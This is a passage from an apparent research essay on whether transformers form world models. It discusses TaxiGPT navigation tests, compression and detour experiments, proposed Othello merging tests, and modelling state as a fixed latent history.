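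Vafa and colleagues' first new test, sequence compression, measures whether a model treats histories that lead to the same state as equivalent. For example, two rides with the same destination that reach the same intersection by different routes should allow exactly the same continuations. All of the trained transformers did badly on this test. A second test measures whether the model distinguishes histories that lead to different states. The model trained on random walks did well on this one despite doing badly on the first, while those trained on shortest or nearly shortest paths did badly on both.

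Another test forces the model to take detours. Teoh and colleagues replace the model's turn with a random legal one 75% of the time and measure the share of rides that remain valid. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used a harsher version on a model called TaxiGPT, forcing the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. TaxiGPT then made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides.

The later experiments suggest that TaxiGPT loses track of its position during long, unusual rides, a less drastic explanation for these failures than having no proper map. *World Modeling in Transformers* kept the two routes to a shared intersection fixed and moved the destination farther away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the correct shared intersection could be decoded after both routes in 99.8% of conditions, so the model had apparently merged the two histories correctly. Across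 seven ranges of distance, lower compression went with more illegal moves, with a correlation of −0.957.

Long continuations are also a severe test because small error rates add up. A model that made an independent error on 1% of turns would complete 100 turns without a mistake only 37% of the time. A low compression score therefore doesn't show how wrong the model's map is. Teoh and colleagues raised the score to 0.71 by also training the model to predict its next internal vector, but this is still well below the 1.00 of a perfect map.

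The failures still matter for tracking, because a tracked state should stay correct through later events, not just at one moment. Most Othello flips and chess deletions test only the next move, so they could not have detected a similar weakness. An experimenter could adapt the merging test by finding two Othello games that reach the same board by different moves, with the same player to move. Swapping the two games' vectors at the last move should leave the predictions unchanged, and the same flip should work in both games. The experimenter could then continue the games for many moves to see whether the flipped disc still affects later captures.

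How coherent a world model must be depends partly on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't think that perfect performance would prove that a model has one, since a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences. They also describe "local" world models, which work only in some situations, and speculate that general-purpose systems will have only these. TaxiGPT would have a local world model if its internal representation of position were reliable on ordinary rides but not on strange ones.

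### The whole history as a fixed latent

Any changing state can be rewritten as a latent variable that never changes. Let $d^*$ be the complete history a text describes, so that the state at step $t$ is $s_t=f(d^*,t)$. "You take the apple" then does not change $d^*$, but is evidence that the text describes a history in which the apple leaves the chest at that step. No edit can refute this description, because any change to the state can also count as a change of belief about the history. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that an algorithm that fits a network also fits any one-to-one rewriting of it, and that agreement under edits doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. The text may not even determine the history. In an example from Jin and Rinard, "put marker" could make the robot jump to a random place and "turn right" could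 bring it back, place the marker and turn it, with the same visible result. An edit can still show how the model organises its information. Suppose an edit replaces the spoon in the chest with the apple. If the model now answers that the chest holds the apple, still answers that you took the apple earlier, and applies later events to the new contents, it has a current state that can change separately from its record of the past. If it now answers that you took the spoon, the edit has changed its belief about what happened. The first result could still be described as belief in an impossible history, but that description would need a separate entry for every combination of past and present, while a current state and an update rule explain the same predictions much more simply.
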